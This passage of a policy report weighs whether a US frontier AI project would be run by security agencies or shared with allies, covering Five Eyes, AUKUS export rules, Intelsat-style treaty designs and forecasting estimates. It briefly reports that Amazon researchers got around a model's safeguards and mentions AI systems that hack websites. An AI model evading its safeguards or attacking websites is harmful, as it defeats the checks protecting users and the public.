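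The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber* reported that American intelligence agencies already had early access to the models. So when the five countries' cyber agencies issued their joint warning ten days after the order, the other four governments had no assured access to the newest models that prompted the concern.

The order responded to a security flaw and was not aimed at the allies. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and Commerce withdrew the controls after Anthropic improved the safeguards. American organisations that the government trusted got Mythos back first, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. That sequence is a worse sign for an allied project than the original order, because officials had time to decide whom to trust and still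 began with Americans.

Access can also depend on a company's choice. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, did not receive Mythos 5.1 before its release in September. Anthropic had given the model to similar American organisations, according to a Financial Times report cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, expects more such refusals because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset (The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*).

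Membership of Five Eyes could still help an ally get access to American AI. New Statesman (2026) describes *Europe 2031*, a scenario in which the United States sorts its allies into tiers and gives the higher tiers better AI. Britain is in the top tier because it belongs to Five Eyes, while most European countries are in the second. This future is plausible, but a country in the top tier would still be using a model that Americans had decided to build and could withdraw.

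### AUKUS and the export rules

The AUKUS pact is the best test of how quickly close allies can get exemptions from American export rules. Australia, Britain and the United States formed it in September 2021. Its first "pillar" will give Australia nuclear-powered submarines, and its second covers other military technology, including AI. Canada and New Zealand are not members.

In an early trial in Britain in April 2023, the three countries successfully exchanged AI models between their drones and retrained them in flight to recognise new targets. These were small recognition models, which are much easier to share than a model that could help write malware or design weapons.

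Changing the general rules took longer. American law requires licences for exporting many kinds of weapons and military know-how, even to allies. In December 2023 Congress offered Australia and Britain an exemption if the State Department certified that their own export controls were good enough. In April 2024 the department still would not certify them, as Harris reported in *When will AUKUS allies receive US export control exemptions?* (2024). It did so that August, and the exemption took effect on 1 September 2024, almost three years after the pact began. A list of technologies still needed a licence.

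This exemption did not help the two allies when Washington restricted Anthropic's models. It applies to the State Department's rules on weapons, while the Commerce Department controls most commercial technology under a separate system. Commerce had relaxed its own rules for Australia and Britain in April 2024, but those concessions did not prevent it from imposing a new restriction on one company by letter in June 2026. An allied AI project would need an exemption that covered model weights and that a department could not suspend by letter.

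Building something together has been slower still. The partners announced the first "signature project" under the second pillar in May 2026. Britain will lead work on three devices for underwater drones, including a sonar and a submarine-detecting sensor, and all three navies should be able to use them from 2027. The Ministry of Defence's *UK sets pace on new undersea sensors to detect threats* describes the partners' tests of the technology in San Diego. An ally is leading part of a shared programme here, but the part is narrow and the partners can divide the work. A frontier training run is much harder to divide.

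In December 2026 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, published *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver*, a critical assessment of the second pillar. The paper credits the pillar with useful arrangements for cooperation and experiments, but warns that successful experiments do not by themselves give soldiers and sailors anything to use. Its author, Bryce Barros, would judge the partners partly by how quickly they get from an agreed need to a working capability. By that standard, more than five years from the pact to the first devices would be far too slow for a race to build AIR-10.

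Australia's experience with the AUKUS submarines also shows that an ally can contribute a lot of money and get little control. Australia has committed A$368 billion over three decades, some of it for American and British production, according to Reuters' *Australia's Albanese says AUKUS remains 'full steam ahead' after Trump call*. In return, it expects to buy several American submarines from around 2030, but it has no authority to run the US Navy's submarine programme.

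### The case for an allied intelligence lead

The Five Eyes agencies, which are best placed to make a joint project work, are already used to working together. They exchange staff, share secrets over secure networks and can generally rely on one another's security checks. A project could therefore include vetted British or Canadian researchers without years of negotiation over how to share classified information. This would ease the shortage of cleared staff somewhat, but it would not help the many Chinese-born researchers in American laboratories get clearance.

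The alliance could also offer useful skills and resources. Britain's AI Security Institute has staff who can test frontier models, and Google DeepMind is based in London. Canada has strong AI research and plenty of hydroelectric power. Intelligence from five countries would be valuable training data for a model that broke codes or tracked foreign armies. If a Chinese theft of model weights frightened all five governments, their signals-intelligence agencies would be an obvious place to start organising a response.

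But almost all of this would help protect, staff or test a project. The United States already has the companies and most of the computing needed to start one. Isambard-AI in Bristol, Britain's most powerful supercomputer when it opened in 2025, has 5,448 AI chips, about 1.4% of the 400,000 planned for OpenAI's site at Abilene. Britain could regulate DeepMind's London offices, but DeepMind belongs to Google, whose largest data centres are mostly in the United States. An American president could therefore start a project without the allies, but they would need his cooperation, or that of companies he can regulate, to start a comparable one.

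The 1943 partnership was more equal at the start, since Britain had the early science and some influence over the uranium. None of the four allies now has comparable leverage over frontier AI. The alliance also leaves out Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, and the Netherlands, which builds the machines needed to make them. The partners that the United States gathered in November 2026 to protect AI supply chains included Japan, South Korea, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, as well as Britain and Australia. *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (News, 2026) lists ten signatories, and Canada and New Zealand are not among them.

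The members disagree on what to do about frontier AI. In September, Australia and Canada joined about 20 governments in calling for measures to control frontier models. Britain did not sign, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), and President Trump wants American companies to press ahead. A committee of these governments could easily split over whether to stop a training run, a decision that a project's leader has to make.

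Shared leadership would become more likely if American companies came to depend on allied electricity or data centres, or if a future president wanted a partnership that no single country could abuse. Even then, it is hard to see why a president would choose signals-intelligence agencies to run it. These agencies could more plausibly share a smaller system for their own work. The NSA and GCHQ might, for instance, take an American company's finished model, train it further on intercepted messages and use it together to break codes. They could lead that project jointly without any say over the frontier model they started with.

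## Multinational projects run by treaty or partnership

Five Eyes has no known body that could own an AI model or hire a company to build one, but governments can create such a body by treaty. The United States and its allies did this in 1964 for communications satellites. Several writers now want allies to build AI together in a similar way, without putting their intelligence services in charge.

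### Intelsat

In the May 1961 speech that set the goal of a Moon landing, President Kennedy also promised a worldwide system of communications satellites. The United States had the technology and money to build it alone. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, gives three reasons the country sought partners anyway. The Soviet Union had just put the first man in space, and American officials wanted a quick success that would impress poorer countries. They also wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a private network that mainly served rich countries. Finally, the system needed ground stations abroad, which other governments had to build or permit.

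In 1962 Congress provided for a private company, COMSAT, to represent the United States. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed a temporary treaty that created Intelsat. Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) sets out each member's votes, which matched its share of the costs. The United States had 61 out of 100, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. (Forethought gives the American figure as 60.1, but the other members' votes in the treaty add up to 39.)

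When members could not agree unanimously, a simple majority settled ordinary matters, so the United States could win those votes alone. Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts and the choice of satellite, needed 12.5 votes more than the United States, the largest member, had. Britain and France together could supply them. If sixty days passed without agreement on certain urgent matters, the requirement fell to 8.5 extra votes, the combined total of Canada, Australia and Japan. The Europeans could therefore delay the Americans on those matters, but not stop them if the other three allies agreed.

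COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build it. Members could use inventions from the shared contracts in the system without paying royalties, but the treaty excluded inventions related to rockets, which could also carry nuclear warheads. The United States could therefore share satellite technology and keep the more dangerous rocket technology to itself. Keeping back only the dangerous technology would be harder in an AI project, because the same model might translate documents and plan cyberattacks.

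Intelsat's first satellite went up in April 1965, and the system reached every continent by 1969. Washington got its favourable terms quickly partly because it promised to renegotiate them later. The permanent treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), took effect in 1973. It capped each board member's share of the votes at 40% and let a measure pass if all but three members supported it, however many votes those three held. The United States therefore could not block a measure unless at least three other board members also withheld their support. COMSAT lost its role as manager by 1979, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

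The United States accepted this loss of control because it expected its technical lead to shrink anyway, and because the decisions it cared about most came early. Forethought notes that an American lead in AI might grow instead. In that case a president would have little reason to promise allies more votes later.

### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies the satellite model to AI. Its author calls it work in progress, doesn't plan to develop it further and expects many of the details to be wrong. The proposal's central idea, according to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), is to let allies influence a few important decisions while the United States runs the project day to day.

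The project's nine founders would be the Five Eyes countries, chosen because they already share secrets, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, chosen because the semiconductor industry depends on their companies. Taiwan would not be a founder, because its presence might keep China away, but it could join later.

Ownership would be divided as follows:

- the United States would hold 52% of the equity;
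- the other eight founders would hold 15% between them;
- countries that obeyed the project's limits on AI training would receive 10%, even if they had not joined;
- other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages.

One or more existing companies, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, would develop the models under contract. Member countries would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations without the project's approval. Inspectors would check that approved outside models could not do much to automate AI research. If the rules worked, only the project could build AIR-10. But the US government would have to restrict its own companies, which the present administration has refused to do.

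The project would have three safeguards against an American takeover. Half of its computing would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine founders would have access to "kill switches" that could shut down the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them.

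Cryptographers know how to divide a key in this way. The project could hide the key in the curve of a degree-five polynomial, which takes six points to determine, and give each founder one point. Five founders who pooled their points would learn nothing about the key, because infinitely many such curves pass through any five points.

This would protect a stored model better than one in use, because a data centre has to unlock the weights to train or run the model. American forces could also seize the data centres on American soil and disable the switches. If one leader could use a kill switch alone, any founder could stop a training run that the other eight wanted. A milder arrangement would let each founder shut down only its own share of the chips.

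### How the votes would work

With 52% of the votes, the United States could make every ordinary decision alone. In Forethought's summary, major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, which means six of the nine, so any four founders could block one. These decisions include which company gets the contract, what limits to put on the model's values and loyalties, and when to deploy it. The Five Eyes countries would be one founder short, so they would need the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea or Germany to join them.

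How much the two-thirds vote would add to this depends on which equity carries votes. The draft treaty distributes votes "in proportion to equity" but gives companies no votes. It also lists influence over decisions as a benefit for member countries, so non-members would probably get no votes from the 10% set aside for well-behaved countries. The table shows how the American share changes.

| Equity that carries votes | US share of votes | Further equity the US needs for two-thirds |
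|---|---|---|
| All of it | 52% | 14.7 points |
| The founders' 67 points, plus 23 points bought entirely by countries | 58% | 8 points |
| The founders' 67 points, plus the 10 reserved points | 68% | None |
| The founders' 67 points only | 78% | None |

If all the equity counted, the nine founders together would have 67%, a third of a percentage point above the two-thirds needed for a major decision. Almost any founder could then block a decision unless the others found support outside the group. If only the founders' equity counted, the United States could win a two-thirds vote alone. It would have this power at the start, before anyone had bought the 23%, and would keep it if companies bought all of it. The American share would fall below two-thirds only if countries outside the founding group held more than 11 points of voting equity.

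The founders' separate consent would then be the only check on the United States, but the draft treaty omits it. It requires only two-thirds of the votes, even for amendments. Read literally, the treaty could let the United States make every decision from the first day, including changes to the rules. This is probably a drafting mistake, since the summary includes the founders' consent, but allied governments would have to correct it before signing.

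Even with that consent restored, the United States would control most of the development. Starting or stopping a training run is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could do either alone, within a safety policy approved by two-thirds of the votes. The allies could veto deployment. In terms of primary control, this would be closer to an American project with allied vetoes than to one that the nine countries led together.

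Forethought leaves open who would cast the American vote. COMSAT cast it in Intelsat, but the president could give the job to the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of Energy. A security agency could therefore be the most powerful member of a treaty organisation.

### A partnership in which allies have no votes

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes a partnership between the United States, allied governments and AI companies in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). He considers several ways to share decisions, such as unanimity, one vote per country or votes in proportion to funding, and thinks they all risk deadlock or the United States being outvoted. He thinks the US government would most likely make the decisions after informing or consulting the others. Allies could object, and they could leave and withdraw their funding.

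The partners would start with a pilot project. They would order the next generation of AI chips in advance, build one large cluster, probably in the United States, and train a frontier model on it. If that went well, they would buy a new generation of chips every year or two. Eventually the project might get first claim on the best chips. That would draw private developers into the project without banning them from training their own models.

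Allies could use the finished model over the internet, or the project could send the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country. Belfield compares the second option to an enrichment plant that supplies uranium to nuclear power stations under inspection. An ally with its own copy of the model would still have no vote on the training.

He compares the partnership with a private project and a purely national one, and ranks the partnership first on five of seven qualities, including legitimacy, safety and resistance to misuse. It comes second to the national project on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are one author's judgements and depend on allies having real influence. If the US government only informed them of its decisions, the project would be little more legitimate than a national one.

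Belfield's favourite precedent is the F-35 fighter. Britain, Canada, Australia, the Netherlands and others helped pay for it, and their contributions affected how much technology they received and which subcontracts their companies could bid for. The programme also became notorious for delays and rising costs. A Defense Department office runs it, so an AI project that copied it closely would be run by the Pentagon and partly funded by allies.

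### A "CERN for AI"

Other proposals take their name from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Twelve European governments founded it in 1954 to share the cost of machines that none wanted to buy alone. Each member state has one vote in its council, and scientists publish their results openly. Belfield sees the same reason to share costs in AI, because training clusters have become too expensive for universities and smaller countries. He also likes that CERN made a separate decision to build each larger machine as it grew.

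But he rejects CERN as a model for frontier AI because particle physics has few military uses and frontier AI has many. Scientists from rival countries who worked together at an AI laboratory might be able to steal a weapon, which is not a risk at CERN. CERN is also slow. Its council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and the machine started up in 2008.

| Design | Who decides | Security | Legitimacy | Speed |
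|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | The US on most matters; founders share major decisions | Encrypted weights in several countries | Allied vetoes, but only nine founders | Needs a treaty; temporary terms could help |
| Allied partnership | The US, after consulting allies | US agencies guard the main site | Several democracies take part, without votes | Pilot first, then a new stage every year or two |
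| CERN for AI | Member states, with one vote each | Poor fit with secret weights | Broadest, especially if rivals join | Slow if it follows CERN's example |

A CERN for AI could still do useful work on safety or on scientific models that don't need to be secret, but it is much less likely to build the first AIR-10.

### Why the United States might join

Money is currently a weak reason for a multinational project. If Forethought's project cost $50 billion and everyone who bought equity paid in proportion, the United States would pay about $29 billion, the other founders about $8 billion and outside buyers about $13 billion. The 10% of equity given away would raise nothing. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to spend about $8 billion every four days in 2026. The argument would be stronger if Forethought is right that the largest training run could cost $1 trillion by the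 end of the decade, because the other founders would then pay about $170 billion.

Chips give the allies more influence than money does. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on German lasers and mirrors. Forethought suggests that the Netherlands and Germany could threaten to withhold equipment from an American project or to sell equipment to China. It also points out that the United States did not depend on its allies in a comparable way when it founded Intelsat.

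But a ban on new equipment would leave American companies' existing data centres running, and it would take time to slow the supply of new chips. If AIR-10 is only a year or two away, the threat might come too late. Belfield thinks allies might build a joint project without the United States, but calls this very much a second-best choice, partly because Japan and South Korea rely on American military protection. The supply-chain agreement Washington signed with several partners in November 2026 suggests that it can also get cooperation on chips without offering votes.

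Attracting talent is a better reason to make the project multinational. British and Canadian researchers might prefer a project in which their governments had some influence, and so might Americans who distrusted their own president. Forethought expects that staff would accept strict security more readily in an international project. But an American company can already hire many of these people, so the advantage would matter most if the alternative were a secret national project.

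### Why it might refuse

An international project would take time to set up. Intelsat's first treaty came two years after Congress passed the law behind it, and COMSAT had already ordered the first satellite by then. If AI negotiations began in January 2027 and also took two years, they would finish in 2029, possibly after a company had built AIR-10. The Quebec Agreement is evidence that two wartime leaders can move faster, but they only had to repair one partnership. An AI project would need nine countries to agree on equity, inspections and the wording of a treaty.

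The risk of leaks would also grow with each country that held part of the model or sent staff. Belfield would keep the main cluster in the United States under the protection of American security agencies. He points to Five Eyes as proof that allies can keep shared secrets. That precedent applies less to Forethought's plan, because the four founding countries with the most influence over chips are outside the alliance. Strict security would also slow the project, since researchers might have to work in windowless rooms without their phones or usual software.

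The United States also no longer has the motive it had for Intelsat. In 1961 it wanted to win over other countries by giving them access to a new technology, but in June 2026 it cut off even its closest allies from Anthropic's strongest models. A later president might value allied support more, particularly after an incident that affected several countries.

Forethought thinks an international project is most likely if American leaders come to expect an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI research. Other governments would then fear losing all their power and might take much greater risks to get a share. But the same belief would give a president a strong reason to keep the technology under American control. Forethought thinks leaders are more likely to treat AI as something like electricity or the internet, in which case sharing costs would be a bigger reason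 to join.

By December 2026, no government appeared to have adopted any of these designs. The European Commission came closest in February 2025, when it announced a €20 billion fund for large AI computing centres and compared them to a CERN for AI. The centres are meant to give European companies and scientists the computing power to train their own models, so the users would decide what to train and would keep the results.

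## Estimating the probability

A security agency would lead a US project only if the government started one early enough to build the system and then put that agency in charge. Multiplying the probabilities of these two steps gives an estimate. The published figures support estimates from about 5% to 45%, and the middle of that range comes from a workshop of eleven people. The estimate depends mostly on which past technologies AI resembles.

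### The 2025 workshop

Anderson-Samways and Delaney's *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports on a three-hour online workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. Between them, the experts had worked for the Defense Department, the CIA, an intelligence research agency, an Energy Department laboratory and two large AI companies.

The workshop used the IDEA protocol, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Participants first wrote down their own forecasts and reasons in private. They then saw the other participants' answers under pseudonyms, looked at data on past technologies, debated where they disagreed and gave final numbers. The organisers averaged these numbers without asking the group to agree.

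In the main question, participants assumed that someone in the United States builds the first AIR-10 by the end of 2035, and estimated the probability that a government-led project builds and acquires it. Their estimates therefore leave out the chance that AIR-10 comes later or that China builds it first. A reader who thinks there is a 70% chance of an American AIR-10 by 2035 would multiply every probability of a project below by 0.7.

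| Question | All participants | Forecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government-led project builds and acquires the first AIR-10 | 34% | 28% | 40% |
| If so, a military or intelligence body controls it | 46% | 40% | 53% |

The 34% divides among the five forms of project as follows:

- government-led consortium, 14%;
- single private contractor, 9%;
- government laboratory, 4%;
- nationalisation midway, 4%;
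- legal compulsion, 3%.

Participants were very unsure of the main figure. Each gave a range that they were 90% confident would contain the estimate of an ideal forecaster with all the information anyone could gather. On average, these ranges ran from 11% to 61%.

### The participants' reasons

Three participants thought that national security concerns could push the government into a project, especially if a Chinese system were close to or ahead of the American ones. One added that the government had often led risky technology projects in the past, though less often since the Cold War.

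More participants gave reasons against. Four expected officials to prefer a supporting role because those officials believe in markets or lack expertise. Four thought AIR-10 might arrive within a few years, before a slow government had acted. Another reason was that AIR-10 would not look dramatic from outside, since it speeds up research rather than, for example, designing a weapon. One participant wrote, "I expect labs to easily break it without any government attention."

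A consortium came out as the most likely form, mainly because four participants thought the government would not want to pick a winner among the companies. A consortium might also need little public money if the companies were already paying for their own work. The difficulty is that the companies are rivals. A single contractor would be simpler to manage, and that company would get money and some legal protection for building something it already wanted to.

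The other three forms did worse. Four participants said government laboratories were too far behind in computing and talent. Nationalisation and legal compulsion looked politically unacceptable, though five thought a sudden advance by a military adversary would make compulsion more likely. Two also pointed out that compulsion is unnecessary for companies already trying to build AIR-10.

Four participants argued that the government would want a project mainly for national security and so would give control of it to a security agency. Three cited the Defense Department's large budget and bipartisan support. Participants gave more varied reasons for civilian control, most of them raised by only one person each, including the poor optics of a military project, the difficulty of employing foreigners, and the Energy Department's better computers. One participant expected the first AIR-10 to be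 a general system and the Defense Department to control a later version adapted for military use.

The national-security argument is the most persuasive of these, but it is weaker than its popularity in the workshop suggests. Congress wanted nuclear weapons for national security in 1946 and still put a civilian commission in charge of making them.

**How far to trust the numbers.** The discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. Participants' first answers to the main question explained about 90% of the variation in their final ones, and their ranges stayed about 50 percentage points wide on average. On the question about military control, several people at first forgot to assume that a project existed and had to correct their answers.

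With only eleven participants, one person changing their estimate by 33 points would move the average by three. Anderson-Samways and Delaney also warn that there is little evidence that this kind of forecasting works over many years. They cite two studies of the older Delphi method, on which IDEA is based, and one study of long-range forecasts about things that change slowly. A government takeover of AI development could happen quickly. Participants noted that the 2028 and 2032 presidential elections made the question harder.

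### Past technologies as a starting point

Forecasters often begin with a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to suggest a starting probability. Anderson-Samways and Delaney collected 35 American innovations in five such classes and counted how many came from government-led projects.

| Reference class | What it contains | Government-led |
|---|---|---|
| Megaprojects | Projects costing more than 0.1% of US GDP | 78% |
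| Ambitious technologies | Hard but feasible goals of serious scientific fields | 63% |
| Dual-use technologies | Inventions with both helpful and harmful uses | 57% |
| General-purpose technologies | Widely used inventions with effects across the economy | 40% |
| Past AI developments | Historically significant, much-cited American AI models | 23% |

AIR-10 would arguably belong to all five classes, so the estimate depends largely on which class is used. Treating it as another megaproject gives a starting estimate of 78%, compared with 23% for another AI model.

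The simple average of the five rates is 52%. The organisers also gave participants an interactive tool, which estimated how much each feature had raised or lowered the chance of government leadership and then predicted the result for a technology with all the features. Using equal weights, the tool produced 59%, with a 90% range of 21% to 88%, so the 35 cases leave the estimate very uncertain.

Equal weights are hard to defend. Governments led most megaprojects partly because nobody else could pay for them, but the largest technology companies can now pay for AI projects of that size, so much of the reason for the 78% no longer applies. The 23% for past AI is also an imperfect guide, because few past models cost enough or seemed dangerous enough to attract a government takeover. Giving past AI half the weight and dividing the rest equally among the other classes produces a weighted average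 of 41%.

Eight participants raised their forecasts because of the data, but the group's final forecasts were still far below 59%. The participants evidently thought history was a poor guide because today's AI companies are strong.

After the workshop, the organisers looked at who had controlled the past projects. A simple average across the classes suggested a 77% chance of military or intelligence control. The participants never saw this figure, and their 46% might have been higher if they had. But many of the government's large technical projects date from the Second World War and the Cold War, so the 77% would be too high for a project that began in a calmer period.

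An exploratory essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Will the US government control the first AGI*, found a much lower rate using an earlier list that Anderson-Samways had compiled. The US government controlled 7.7 of 27.5 technologies, or 28%. The counts are fractional because several groups developed some of the technologies. The rate is lower partly because the earlier list includes inventions made abroad, such as the car, and the workshop's data does not. The 28% is therefore closer to the chance that the US government controls the first AGI built anywhere, while the workshop's question covers only an American system.

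The essay also divided the cases by circumstance:

- 35% during the world wars and the Cold War, against 19% at other times;
- 38% for expensive technologies, against 24% for cheaper ones.

Both patterns make sense, but both rest on very few cases. Only eight technologies counted as expensive, and the government controlled three of them, so reclassifying one would move the 38% by more than twelve points. The list also omits obvious candidates such as CRISPR gene editing and the F-35 fighter. The peacetime figure is probably the better guide to 2026, but a crisis over Taiwan or proven Chinese theft of model weights would make the wartime figure more relevant.

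### Combining the two questions

The workshop's averages give a chance of about 16% (0.34 × 0.46) for a security-led project, about 18% (0.34 × 0.54) for a civilian-led project, and 66% for no government-led project. The table shows the same calculation for other sources. Metaculus, a website that combines its members' forecasts, did not ask these questions about security control, so its rows use the workshop's 46%.

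| Source | Any government-led project | Security share | Security-led | Civilian-led | No project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop, everyone | 34% | 46% | 16% | 18% | 66% |
| Workshop forecasters | 28% | 40% | 11% | 17% | 72% |
| Workshop experts | 40% | 53% | 21% | 19% | 60% |
| Past technologies, equal weights | 59% | 77% | 45% | 14% | 41% |
| Metaculus, figure cited in the workshop report | 13% | 46% | 6% | 7% | 87% |
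| Metaculus, same question, July 2025 | 15% | 46% | 7% | 8% | 85% |
| Metaculus, AGI question, October 2026 | 11% | 46% | 5% | 6% | 89% |

The 45% is the least reliable figure here because it is the product of two historical rates, both based largely on wartime and Cold War projects. It is useful mainly as an estimate for someone who thinks AI companies have changed nothing.

The 13% comes from Metaculus' *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023). By July 2025, the forecast for governments had risen to 15%, and the forecast for companies was 76%. The forecasts for all the answers added up to 106%, so scaling them to total 100% puts governments nearer 14%.

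A similar Metaculus question (2021) is whether the research group responsible for developing the first AGI will be part of a government project. The forecast was 10% in February 2025. On 26 October 2026, after the hacks, the export-control order and the White House accord, it was 11%, from 97 forecasters.

These Metaculus figures are not directly comparable with the workshop's. They cover governments everywhere, which should raise them, but they concern a different and probably later system. A company working under a government contract might also count as a private developer, and workshop participants considered this arrangement the second most likely form of government-led project. Even so, the gap between 11% and 34% is large enough to suggest real disagreement, and the workshop's forecasters were closer to Metaculus than its experts were.

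**Why multiplying averages is only approximate.** Let *p* be one participant's probability of a project, and *q* the same person's probability of security control if there is a project. The group's proper estimate is the average of *p × q*, which follows this rule:

average of (*p × q*) = (average *p* × average *q*) + covariance of *p* and *q*

The covariance is positive if the people who think a project likely also tend to expect security control. Suppose two participants answered, one with 10% and 20% and the other with 58% and 72%. Their averages would be the workshop's 34% and 46%, which multiply to 16%. But the proper estimate is the average of their individual products, 2% and 42%, which is 22%. If they swapped their second answers, the averages would stay the same but the proper estimate would fall to 9%.

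The workshop's experts gave higher answers to both questions than its forecasters did. That difference alone adds about 0.4 percentage points to the estimate, which is too little to matter. Differences within each group could add or subtract more. The organisers published every participant's forecasts, so anyone can do the calculation person by person.

Uncertainty about the 34% chance of a project matters much more. If that chance is between 11% and 61%, and the security share stays at 46%, the chance of a security-led project ranges from 5% to 28%. Uncertainty about the 46% would widen that range further.

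### Adjusting for later evidence

The adjustments below use invented but explicit numbers, so that a reader who disagrees can replace them.

**Faster AI progress.** If AIR-10 arrives soon, the government has less time to start a project. Suppose the chance of a government-led project is 20% if AIR-10 arrives before 2029 and 45% if it arrives between 2029 and 2035. These numbers match the workshop's 34% if there was a 44% chance of early arrival. Someone who now puts early arrival at 70% gets:

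0.70 × 20% + 0.30 × 45% = 27.5%

There is some evidence for a change in this direction. Between June and late October 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system moved from February 2033 to November 2030. Expectations of a state project moved much less, over a longer period. The median on Metaculus' *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* was May 2028 in December 2024 and February 2028 in October 2026.

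Faster progress could also frighten officials into acting. AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI development, describes major government intervention as unlikely before someone builds an automated research engineer. It predicts that governments will consider extreme measures after that. If so, intervention would begin when companies were already close to AIR-10, and the result would depend on whether officials could take over a project within months. In the scenario, the government is in a close partnership with the leading company by 2027 and has control over important decisions on training and deployment. A reader who finds this convincing would have reason to raise the 20% for early arrival, perhaps to 35%, which would bring the total to 38%.

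**An intelligence chief coordinating policy.** Jay Clayton's appointment to head the Super Intelligence Force bears mostly on the security share, which is 46% before this adjustment, or odds of 0.85 (46 to 54). It seems generous to treat the appointment as 1.2 times as likely in a world where a later project is security-led as in one where it is civilian-led. Multiplying the odds by 1.2 raises them to 1.02 and the security share to about 51%.

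The ratio should be small because the Force's job is to supervise AI developers. Discussing AI systems that hack websites, Clayton tells developers in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), "If your product does that, you are responsible." Someone preparing to take over the models would have less reason to insist that they belong to the companies. The Force's leadership is also mixed, with only one of its three reported vice chairs coming from the Defense Department, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

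The Genesis Mission is evidence against a security-led project because it shows that this president will put a large AI programme in the Energy Department. But it mostly applies AI to science, so a likelihood ratio of 0.8 is probably enough, which brings the security share back down to 45%. The administration's request for $46 billion of AI infrastructure in the defence budget deserves a larger ratio because the money is on the scale of a frontier project. A ratio of 1.3 raises the share to about 52%.

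Combining that share with the 27.5% chance of a project gives 14% for a security-led project and 13% for a civilian-led one. A year of dramatic events has moved the security-led estimate by only two points because faster progress and the defence request have opposite effects on it.

**Loosening the definition of "leading"** changes the answer more than any of the events above. Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* gave a 75% chance of "soft" nationalisation of at least one frontier company and a 40% chance of the "hard" kind. Only two people had answered, so the numbers are worthless as forecasts, but they illustrate how much the answer depends on the wording. Eighty forecasters gave only a 20% chance that the US government would take control of any American AI company or project before 2029, on a question listed beside one by the Metaculus user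 will_aldred (2024).

The estimate would be higher if "leading" also included cases in which a company builds AIR-10 alone and the government takes control of it within a year. Using the workshop's original figures, if this happened in 30% of the futures without a government-led project, it would add 0.66 × 0.30, or 20 points, to the 34%. If security agencies took control in 60% of these cases, their total would rise from 16% to about 28%. An addition of this size is reasonable, given that some workshop participants expected the government to step in only at that stage.

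### An allied coalition

Anderson-Samways and Delaney did not ask about an allied coalition. Their question counts an AI system as American if Americans make the main decisions or an American entity owns the resulting intellectual property, so a project that five governments shared equally might fall outside it. By contrast, *Will the US government control the first AGI* counts a joint project as American if the US government holds at least half the decision-making power, so it would include Forethought's plan for an "Intelsat for AGI".

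It is still possible to bound the probability, because a project led by Five Eyes would have to meet several conditions at once:

- the United States wants a state project run by security agencies;
- it gives allies a real share of the decisions on training and deployment;
- the countries' intelligence agencies run the shared project, and not a defence office or a new treaty organisation.

The workshop's 16% is a rough upper limit on the probability of the first condition, since a president who did not want such a project for the United States would be unlikely to want to share one. The other two conditions need judgement. The US government's refusal to exempt its allies from the June 2026 export order suggests a low chance of shared decisions. The published plans for allied AI projects mostly give the work to companies, defence officials or new organisations.

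| Assumptions | Security-led state project | Allies share decisions | Intelligence agencies run it | Five Eyes leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11% | 5% | 20% | 0.1% |
| Middle | 16% | 10% | 25% | 0.4% |
| High | 21% | 20% | 50% | 2.1% |

To get above 5%, someone who accepted the 16% would have to believe, for example, that the United States would share control 60% of the time and would choose the intelligence agencies in 55% of those cases. Neither figure seems plausible. A project that the allies started without the United States is unlikely enough to ignore here.

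An allied coalition of any kind is more likely than one run by intelligence agencies. If allies had a 10% chance of sharing control of a state project, whoever ran it, the overall probability of a coalition would be about 3% (the 34% chance of a state project × 10%).

### Signs to watch

New evidence can change the chance of a project, the choice of agency, or both. The table separates these directions.

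| Question | Towards a security-led project | Towards a civilian-led project | Towards no project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs the contracts? | The Defense Department hires a company to train a frontier model and deliver it | The Energy Department signs the same kind of contract | Agencies keep buying licences for finished models |
| Who can halt a training run? | A defence or intelligence official | A civilian official | Only the company |
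| Who holds the weights? | The NSA or a military data centre has a copy it can use freely | A national laboratory has one | Reviewers see the model briefly and must delete any copy |
| Whose budget line pays? | Congress approves frontier-scale computing for the Pentagon and lets it train models there | Congress gives the Energy Department tens of billions of dollars for training | Companies pay for their own training |
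| Whose clearances apply? | Researchers need Defense Department or intelligence clearances | They need the Energy Department's Q clearance | Most need no clearance |

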